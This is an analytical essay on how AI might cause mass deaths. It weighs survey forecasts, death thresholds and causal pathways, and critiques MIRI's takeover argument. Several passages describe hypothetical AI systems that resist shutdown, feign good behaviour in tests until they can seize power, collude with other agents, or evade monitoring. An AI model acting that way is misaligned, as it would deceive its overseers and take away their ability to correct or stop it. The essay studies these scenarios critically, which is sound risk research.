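# How AI could cause mass deaths: why expert forecasts leave out the mechanism, and what a plausible account must include

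## What counts as mass deaths and as a causal pathway

Computer scientists, forecasters, security specialists and policy researchers who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) study how it could cause deaths on the scale of a great war or pandemic. Much of the published evidence consists of probabilities. Research groups ask specialists how likely AI is to kill a million people, or a tenth of humanity, by some date, and report the average or median answer. Few of these figures come with an explanation of how the people would die.

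In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts who rated false or misleading information gave it, on average, a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. Catastrophic harm included more than one million deaths, which is the first meaning given in Axios' news story about the study, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The description that the experts saw mentions people who act on false beliefs and come to physical, emotional or material harm, but it doesn't explain how false information could kill a million people. One expert might have pictured a population refusing a vaccine during an epidemic, while another might have pictured no deaths, because losses above $100 billion and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy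 also counted. Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that their experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the threshold.

The 12.8% comes from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities when data are scarce. The method here was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The 12.8% is the average share they gave the top level.

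Other studies also ask superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* makes clear that this record covers short time horizons. Forecasting for 2050 or 2100 is a different task. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Many published numbers are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if AI advances quickly.

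### How many deaths

Studies and laws set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53 (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the number of people at 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so the number is a policy choice.

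The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two events of very different size, either of which could be behind a headline about "AI catastrophe." The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The larger is an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, and the larger one between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

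Several other thresholds fall between these. The same institute used 100,000 deaths in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, where 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by people. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, discusses a definition that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. It also notes that researchers define extinction differently, and that some count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

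| Deaths | Compared with one million | Where the line appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/20,000 | SB 53 (which also counts serious injuries); smaller event in the Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI risks |
| 100,000 | 1/10 | Forecasting Research Institute study of epidemics |
| 1 million | 1 | Saeri and colleagues |
| 10 million | 10 times | Definition in Willis and colleagues |
| About 800 million (10% of humanity) | 800 times | Larger event in the Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI risks |
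| About 8 billion (extinction) | 8,000 times | Studies of human extinction |

The gap between one million and 800 million deaths matters most when reading the surveys, because writers use "catastrophic" for both. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference as one reason their probabilities were higher than those from earlier forecasting tournaments. Their scale is also coarse just below its top category. "Substantial" physical harm ended at 99 casualties and "severe" ran up to a million deaths, so a disaster that killed 500 people and one that killed 900,000 would get the same label.

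A mechanism that could reach one death threshold may be unable to reach a higher one. Wars, famines and epidemics have killed a million people many times, and Willis and colleagues note that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed more than 10 million. No event of the past hundred years has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. To do so, a cause of death has to kill people across continents and continue after governments have noticed it. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey doubted that this would happen, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

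From here on, "mass deaths" means at least one million deaths, and "global catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of the people alive, within five years.

### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

A direct death is one that the event itself inflicts, as when a bomb's blast kills someone. An indirect death follows from the loss of something that people needed to stay alive, such as food, clean water or medical treatment. The indirect toll can be much the larger of the two. Willis and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and they add that researchers understand the direct effects well and can predict the indirect ones less reliably. (Forecasters also speak of a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". There the word describes AI's part in the event, and the deaths themselves could still be indirect.)

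Indirect deaths are hard to count one by one. When a power cut stops a patient's dialysis, the death certificate will probably give kidney failure as the cause. Epidemiologists therefore compare totals:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the event

Suppose that 50,000 people die in a region in a normal winter, and 80,000 die in a winter with a long blackout. The excess is 30,000, and nobody has to decide which of the 80,000 the blackout killed. The method is imperfect because the expected number is itself an estimate, usually from earlier years, and because any deaths the event prevented, such as road deaths avoided when people stayed at home, lower the excess.

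The thresholds make little sense without such a baseline. Willis and colleagues give figures of about 10 million deaths a year from cancer and more than 20 million from cardiovascular disease. Each reaches the 10 million threshold every year, and together they will kill about 150 million people in any five-year period. These deaths are not usually called a global catastrophe, so Willis and colleagues infer that the definition refers to a new and sudden event. They don't limit their own study to such events, because AI might also cause harm slowly as it spreads through critical infrastructure. Slow harm is the hardest kind to detect in mortality figures, because a small excess each year looks much like an ordinary change in the trend.

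Excess deaths measure the total toll of an event. AI's contribution to that toll is the number of deaths expected with AI involved minus the number expected without it. If attackers would have caused the same blackout with older tools, AI added almost nothing to the toll, however many people died.

### What a causal pathway is

A causal pathway is a sequence of steps that starts with something an AI system does, or something people do with it, and ends with people dying. Each step makes the next possible. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses a similar idea, the "chain of harm", for the events between the deployment of an AI system and a harmful outcome. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of real harms and near misses, and counted a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm.

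Those chains could be traced back from events that had already happened. AI has never caused a million deaths, so anyone proposing a pathway to that number has to work forwards and find evidence for each step elsewhere, such as in past blackouts and epidemics or in tests of what AI systems can do. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to do this kind of work. Hoffmann quotes its description of risk modelling as a process aimed at "specifying pathways" by which a risk might become real.

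A risk category such as "cyberattacks" is broader than a causal pathway because it includes many different pathways. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the Delphi study, defines the category of weapons and cyberattacks as using AI to develop cyber weapons, to develop or enhance other weapons, or otherwise to cause mass harm. This definition names mass harm as an outcome but doesn't explain how the tools would lead to it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category is broad, covering both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf tool. Those two would kill by different means, so a safeguard against one might not prevent the other.

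A capability, such as writing malware, is something an AI system can do, typically in a test. For anyone to die, somebody (or the system itself) has to use the capability against something on which lives depend, and the defences have to fail. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to link capabilities to deaths for one kind of attack. It starts from the premise that test results don't establish the overall risk, and it uses a separate model to estimate that risk from them, drawing on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

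A merely conceivable story can be mistaken for a causal pathway because it has a beginning and an end. "An AI system decides that people are in its way, and everyone dies" contradicts no known facts, but it gives no steps between the decision and the deaths, so there is nothing to check. The story could still be true, and some researchers argue that one can reasonably forecast an outcome without knowing how it would come about.

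The claim that hackers with AI tools could kill a million people by attacking the power grid gives a category of threat and a number of deaths, but no causal pathway. Adding that AI models can find and exploit software flaws identifies a capability, but doesn't explain how people would die. A pathway includes the steps between the attack and the deaths: attackers cut the power to a large region, the pumps stop and clean water runs out, hospitals use up their generator fuel, and repairs take longer than people can survive without water, heat or treatment. The number of deaths depends on how many people lose power and for how long, so a pathway that could kill a few thousand people may not be enough to kill a million.

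"AI takes most jobs, and people starve" leaves out a step. Lost wages lead to starvation only if nothing replaces them, whether state benefits, family support or food aid, and the sentence gives no reason why all of these would fail. False information provides a more complete example, in which AI-written falsehoods persuade many people to refuse a vaccine, an epidemic spreads further than it otherwise would, and more of the unvaccinated die. That is a pathway, though a sketchy one, but we can't tell from the 12.8% figure whether any of the experts had it in mind.

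### Where the harm begins

Writers on AI risk usually trace harm to one of four origins, which a blackout can illustrate. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to attack the grid. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the software that balances supply and demand makes an error, and operators who have come to trust it notice too late. In loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. For example, the system itself cuts the power and resists attempts to restore it. Pressure from competition or social change acts earlier in the causal chain. A utility might let go of the staff who could run the grid by hand because its rivals have already done so, and an outage that would once have been over in an hour then lasts a week.

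People who lose power die in the same ways in all four versions. Knowing how the outage started helps with prevention, since catching an attacker and keeping trained staff require different measures, but it is not enough to determine how many people die or what kills them.

The origins also overlap. Saeri and colleagues told their experts that dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with those of the people they serve) or a failure in the system. These three routes are misuse, loss of control and accident. They list competition as a separate category and describe it as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. On that description, competition causes deaths only by making misuse, loss of control or accident more likely.

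Hoffmann divides the cases first by intention. The intentional harms include "harm by design", where a system does damage by working as its makers intended. Military targeting software is an example. "Misuse" is an awkward word for a lawful weapon, although in both cases people deliberately use AI to kill. The unintentional harms include AI errors, failures of the people who supervise a system, and "integration harm", which results from putting a system into a particular setting. Hoffmann warns that intention comes in degrees, since a harm that a developer could easily have foreseen but ignored falls somewhere between accident and intent.

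Existing definitions and records are worst at capturing deaths that originate in slow social change. SB 53 covers only single incidents in which an AI model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. Deaths that build up over years as an economy changes fit none of these categories. They would also be largely missing from the AI Incident Database because, as Hoffmann notes, an incident database cannot easily capture harm that does not occur as a separate event.

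## What experts forecast and what they said about the cause

A forecast of mass deaths may lack a causal pathway because the researchers did not ask the experts how people would die, because they asked and received no answer, or because an expert tried to work out the steps and failed. Only the last is evidence that the expert knows of no pathway. Surveys are badly suited to detecting such failed attempts, since most collect a probability and at best a written comment.

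### Deaths or dollars

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to consider two scenarios for late 2025 to late 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

With business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21.0%, the concentration of power 18.0%, and competition between AI developers or states 16.6%. With pragmatic mitigations, dangerous capabilities and weapons both dropped to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. Adding these percentages together would not give the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. Saeri and colleagues didn't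 ask for that chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

None of the percentages is a forecast of deaths, because harm in any one of the severity scale's ten columns could justify the top rating. The columns covered physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify. They also doubt that the columns are equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million.

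The experts' written comments confirm that some of them counted financial losses alone as catastrophic. An expert on inequality and unemployment pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would be "catastrophic harm" even in a future that was otherwise going well. That loss comes to exactly $100 billion and involves no deaths. An expert commenting on fraud put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, which also comes to $100 billion over five years, and added that AI-assisted scams already exceed it. An expert commenting on cyberattacks reached the same conclusion about them, then compared them to earthquakes, after which people rebuild. Saeri and colleagues had tried to exclude harm at current levels by raising the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks were already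 causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

If an expert used the scale consistently, the chance of a million deaths can't be higher than the chance of catastrophic harm of any kind. In that case, the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is an upper limit on the chance that they cause a million deaths. The ratings include no separate figure for deaths, so that chance could be just under 21% or a tiny fraction of it.

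Axios opened its story on the study with a one-in-five chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does "mass harm that could kill millions". The full definition, which includes financial and social harm as alternatives to deaths, appears further down. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would have come away with a forecast of deaths that the experts never made, and with the figure "millions" instead of the scale's "more than 1 million".

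The panel's estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but they also used a higher death threshold, and nobody knows how much of the difference that explains.

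### What the Delphi experts wrote about physical harm

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how people would die, but the experts could explain their ratings in writing. The paper includes a few of these explanations for each risk, chosen partly for concreteness, meaning that they name a specific mechanism, actor, sector or example. The unpublished explanations are therefore probably vaguer.

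Several of the comments that mention deaths describe far fewer than a million. One expert estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another worried about people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, and put the chance of "severe" harm at 10%, partly because suicides might rise. A third described an intruder using AI tools to manipulate someone with privileged access to a hospital, electricity or water system, and put the chance of severe harm at 5%.

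An expert on unequal performance gave the example of the statistical formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The expert suggested a toll of dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, then asked what to compare it with. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, some of these patients would have died anyway. Few of the other comments deal so directly with how many deaths AI adds.

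The comments that reach a million deaths are much less detailed. An expert on the loss of shared facts wrote that differences of opinion already kill millions of people every year, through political violence and war, and caused more deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. That number is only possible if much of armed conflict counts as disagreement, and the expert didn't separate the deaths AI would add from those that would have happened anyway. An expert on governance failure gave catastrophe a 40% probability, arguing that states racing each other in secret could build autonomous weapons that threaten people far from the intended battlefield. The expert didn't explain how such weapons would come to be used on that scale.

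An expert on misaligned AI came closer to describing a full pathway. In this expert's example, an AI system that controls laboratory experiments creates a harmful virus while trying to solve a problem for people, and the virus leaks and kills humanity. The example includes an origin, an accident and a cause of death, but leaves out how far the virus spreads, why public health measures fail and why nobody survives. Another expert on the same risk predicted that by 2030 AI models could mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but didn't describe what would follow the attacks.

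These experts had space to describe a mechanism, and some used it. An expert who tried to trace a risk to a million deaths, failed, and entered a probability anyway would look the same in the data as one who never tried. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, later told MIT Sloan that weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is particularly well suited to coding, recognising patterns and synthesising information. That is a good reason to expect more attacks, but how many people they would kill depends on other things.

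### Forecasts for two sizes of disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and asked about two disasters. The smaller was an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a median probability of 70% and experts 62%, while the general public gave it 35%. Assuming that such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought it was as likely as not to come by 2035, with a one-in-four chance of it coming in 2031 or earlier.

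Here the forecasters did give causes. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, a category that includes accidents in which nobody means harm. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

This threshold can also be met by either deaths or financial damage, and the two differ greatly in severity. A single airliner crash could kill 50 people. Damage of $100 billion is a national disaster, although a cyberattack could in principle do that much without killing anyone. A forecaster who named cyberattacks may have been thinking of ruined companies, and one who named infrastructure errors may have been thinking of a few dozen deaths in a blackout. The ranking is therefore evidence about the likely sources of a serious AI incident, but only weak evidence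 about the likely sources of mass deaths.

For the larger disaster, a global catastrophe related to AI, the Institute counted only deaths (over a tenth of humanity). The experts answered for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

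| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rationales that the Institute summarises are about whether society would cope. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one happened. Both arguments are relevant to how likely mass deaths are, but they would apply to almost any cause of death.

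The forecasters also argued about what counts as an AI catastrophe. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others replied that the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial by themselves.

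Because of this disagreement, the 10% figure doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk. If two states fought a nuclear war in 2070, and every army used AI for planning by then, a forecaster who believes in entanglement might call the war AI-related even if the same states would have fought it with older tools. Counting that war would raise the forecast for AI without any additional deaths.

The Institute's summary ranks the expected causes of only the smaller disaster, and we can't assume the same ranking applies to the larger one. A software error that cuts off a city's electricity could well kill 50 people, but nothing in the answers about the smaller disaster suggests that the forecasters were thinking of failures large enough to kill 800 million.

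### Earlier forecasts of extinction

Older studies mostly concern human extinction or something comparably permanent. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger and colleagues), experts and superforecasters deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and rationales that improved other people's predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament produced an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that superforecasters and specialists differed by about a factor of ten.

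The tournament asked forecasters for their reasons, but a rationale could be persuasive without naming a cause of death. For example, an argument that human-level AI is close, or that humanity has survived every previous technology, may change a forecast a lot.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about the risk from AI worked together to find out why. The participants who were worried about AI ended with a median forecast of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics ended with 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

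The two groups did discuss how hard it would be to kill literally everyone, which is a question about mechanism. That difficulty can't be the main source of their disagreement, because the gap between them stayed very large when the organisers asked about outcomes such as the loss of half the population, which wouldn't require killing the last survivors.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to break the debate into smaller parts. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions, arranged so that the answer to one changes the probability of others. This is closer to a causal pathway than a single number is, but they chose the questions for how informative they are, and an event can be informative without being a step towards anyone's death. For example, forecasters might lower their risk estimates considerably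 if a government banned a certain kind of AI model in 2030, or raise them if a developer admitted to hiding a safety failure, although neither event would itself kill anyone.

The largest of these older surveys, from 2023, included 2,778 AI researchers. The organisers invited people who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The most general version of the question was how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

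The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and Kauk finds that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities, so a headline writer could accurately report either 5% or 16.2%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, complained that the survey named no mechanism. He is right about the question, which goes straight from "AI advances" to extinction. But we can learn little about the respondents from this, because nobody asked them for the steps in between. The question also covers humanity permanently losing control of its future to AI systems, and people could still be alive and even well fed after that. A researcher who answered 5% might have assigned all of it to that outcome and none to mass deaths.

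### Surveys that asked about beliefs or causes

If researchers disagree this much, perhaps they disagree about some particular step. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

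Respondents' beliefs fell into two groups. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI systems off if they misbehave. Others saw future AI as an agent that may escape control and will develop drives such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics gave the statement that we can always turn AI systems off an average of 2.93, and AI safety researchers gave it 1.29.

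A causal account should include the off switch, because an AI system that people can turn off at any moment won't succeed in taking over. An expert who trusts the switch therefore has a reason to forecast a low risk. Someone who thinks the switch will fail still has to explain what an uncontrolled system would do and why that would kill people, and Field's nine statements don't cover this.

Field also found that many respondents were unfamiliar with the arguments for concern. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. That could mean that learning about these ideas makes people worried, or that worried people read more about them. The sample doesn't allow much confidence either way,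 because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered, and only around ten of those who answered were safety researchers.

People who work on these risks professionally give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed their attendees, who included leaders of the AI safety community. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. These respondents know the arguments about mechanism better than almost anyone, but their figure again combines extinction with disempowerment. They are also a self-selected group, since people join it partly because they consider the risk high.

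In November 2026, Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models and also asked for a cause, which the organisers of the original survey had not done. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the human researchers. The cause given was "rogue AI" in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, accidents within organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

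This looks like the clearest answer about mechanism in any of the surveys, but the four options in the prompt describe where harm originates. The prompt's examples of "rogue AI" included systems that pursue flawed objectives to an extreme, seek power or only appear to be under control, but these don't specify how people would die. The means of killing is plainer in the examples for two other options, which were bioterrorism under malicious use and automated warfare under competitive pressure. A model could also add a short explanation, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

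Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgements. The models probably learned them from human writing, including published surveys with similar numbers, and developers' training choices also shaped the answers. More expensive models gave higher probabilities, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which might reflect better reasoning or something more mundane. Even if the answers mostly repeat human writing, the 88% is still useful as rough evidence that people writing about extinction discuss losing control of AI far more than anything that happens afterwards.

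### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post on X, where he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express more fear in private. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views.

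Other people had left AI companies over safety before, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). This time, Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). SiliconANGLE quotes his estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone as ">10% within the next decade".

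Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most of the survey results because it refers to the death of everyone, so financial losses alone can't satisfy it. It is also much higher than one would expect from the surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance, even with rapid progress, of a catastrophe by 2050 that might kill a tenth as many people. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to total extinction in less than half the time. One person's estimate usually deserves less weight than a panel's, though Hubinger works directly on whether advanced models can be controlled.

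Neither man's quoted posts describe how people would die. Coxon said more about his reasons in interviews. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN today's AI is not yet a threat to civilisation, but that he was worried about how fast it is improving and about increasingly autonomous systems. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he described models that know when they are being tested, and said that recent cyber incidents at AI companies had made the danger evident. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the same interview. These points support the claim that people might lose control of an AI system, but they don't explain how that would lead to eight billion deaths.

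Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called the post vague and said it gave no proof or specific examples. The examples she wanted were mostly about the companies: projects that someone could shut down, emails in which leaders ignored warning signs, and laws that Coxon would like to see. The journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg also complained that the post lacked evidence of negligence or wrongdoing. A whistleblower could have satisfied all three without explaining how anyone would die, while a complete causal pathway might not have satisfied them. Their criticism therefore doesn't show that Coxon tried to explain the deaths and couldn't.

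Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asks, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and describes two broad paths that experts worry about: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. A rogue system might develop biological or chemical weapons for someone, cripple infrastructure with an enormous cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. Of these, only the weapons have an obvious cause of death. An account of the cyberattack would also have to explain how the outage leads to deaths, and "centralising power" is too vague to imply any particular cause.

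Two weeks later the Associated Press published its own list, which ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). It begins with AI designing an unstoppable disease, starting a nuclear war or turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The paper clip example comes from a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a harmless goal without limit. It illustrates how a badly chosen goal could be dangerous but, unlike the disease and the war, doesn't describe how people would die.

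Reporters compiled these lists from years of public debate, so we can't use them to determine which of the scenarios, if any, Hubinger based his 10% on. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, has given a similar estimate of 10% to 20%. Axios quotes his comment to CNN about such numbers: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

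## Reasons for forecasting deaths without naming a mechanism

Some of the most worried forecasters explain why they don't say how people would die. They argue that we can sometimes predict how a process will end without predicting its steps, and that a conflict with a much more capable AI would be such a process. Others say that there are many possible routes to disaster, or that any one detailed story is unlikely to come true. Practical limits, such as the length of a survey, would also keep mechanisms out of the published answers even if every expert had one in mind.

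### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. His *Belief in Intelligence* explains how someone can predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. If Garry Kasparov plays chess against a lesser grandmaster, a weak player watching the game can't guess Kasparov's next move but can still predict that he will win. A draw or a loss would prove the prediction wrong. Similarly, when a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive.

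In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than any human at almost every mental task, to defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players. Adler, in a review of the book, explains its distinction between "hard calls", which depend on countless small details, and "easy calls" about where a system will end up. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the steps by which a superintelligence would kill people as a hard call and the deaths as an easy one. Similarly, anyone can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without knowing how its molecules will move.

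Yudkowsky says his airport prediction requires that his friend wants to get him there, can plan well enough to do it, and knows the city. For AI, the corresponding premises are that its goals conflict with people's survival, it is far more capable than its opponents, and this capability is enough to overcome physical limits and delays. The rules of chess guarantee that the players' goals conflict and let a player make any legal move without delay, but outside chess all three premises need support.

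The chess analogy depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that guessing its goals in advance seems hopeless. MIRI relies instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give the system a reason to gather resources and control, including some of the resources people need to live. Anyone who rejects that idea has no reason to expect a contest between people and the system, and so no reason to accept the analogy.

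In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that the conflict is inevitable. Developers can pause training, test a system and change it, so they might end up with AI that has no goal of disempowering anyone. MIRI replies that good behaviour in tests proves little, because a capable system could behave well until it had an opportunity to take power. That reply shows why reassuring test results could mislead us, but it doesn't show that the system would have harmful goals.

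Even if there is a contest and people lose it, they might survive, as a chess player survives losing a game. The blogger titotal similarly objected, in a comment on Soares's essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), that an AI system might do things people don't want without causing their extinction. MIRI argues that an indifferent superintelligence would eventually use up or spoil what people need to live. That is a separate claim about what the winner does afterwards, and the chess analogy doesn't support it.

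To show how large the gap in ability would be, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. In one week they would do almost two hundred years of our work. MIRI also points to the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one. This is good evidence that AI doesn't stop at the human level, but weaker evidence about wars or governments, because a Go program knows all the rules of its game and can practise against itself as often as it likes.

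The size of the gap between AI and human ability matters because a slightly better player often draws or loses. In titotal's view, Soares's essay simply assumes that an early rogue AI would beat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who wrote most of *The Problem*, replied that human intelligence is so far below what is possible that even early systems would be far ahead of it. His example is that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. But pocket calculators have done this for decades, so the example shows only that people are bad at this kind of arithmetic.

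Kraus adds that a superintelligence might face an opponent much stronger than unaided humanity. By the time it exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and people could use cheap models to monitor the more dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents might collude. Kraus thinks that imperfect control could still be enough to prevent collusion on such a scale. Whether it would be enough depends on how AI systems behave towards one another, and the chess analogy provides no evidence about that.

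### Whether intelligence can overcome a bad starting position

Chess provides some evidence on how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1,100 played Stockfish, a program rated around 3,500. These ratings imply that the amateur would win about one in 1.3 million games if both sides started with all their pieces. The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without its two bishops, and about one in fifty when it started without a rook.

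A commenter pointed out a flaw in this test, which had seemed like good news for the side with more resources. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will make no mistakes, so it avoids the risky attacks that often work against people. LeelaQueenOdds, whose developers trained it against a model of strong human players, starts without its queen and still beats players much stronger than the amateur. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that a version with more varied handicaps overcomes them more often than not.

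Strong players can still beat a chess program that starts with a large enough handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the international master Kacper Drozdowski convincingly beat Leela in test games that it started without either knight. He had not done so when Leela started without its queen and he started without a knight. The test games allowed one extra second per move, and the organisers chose a stricter clock for the public challenge.

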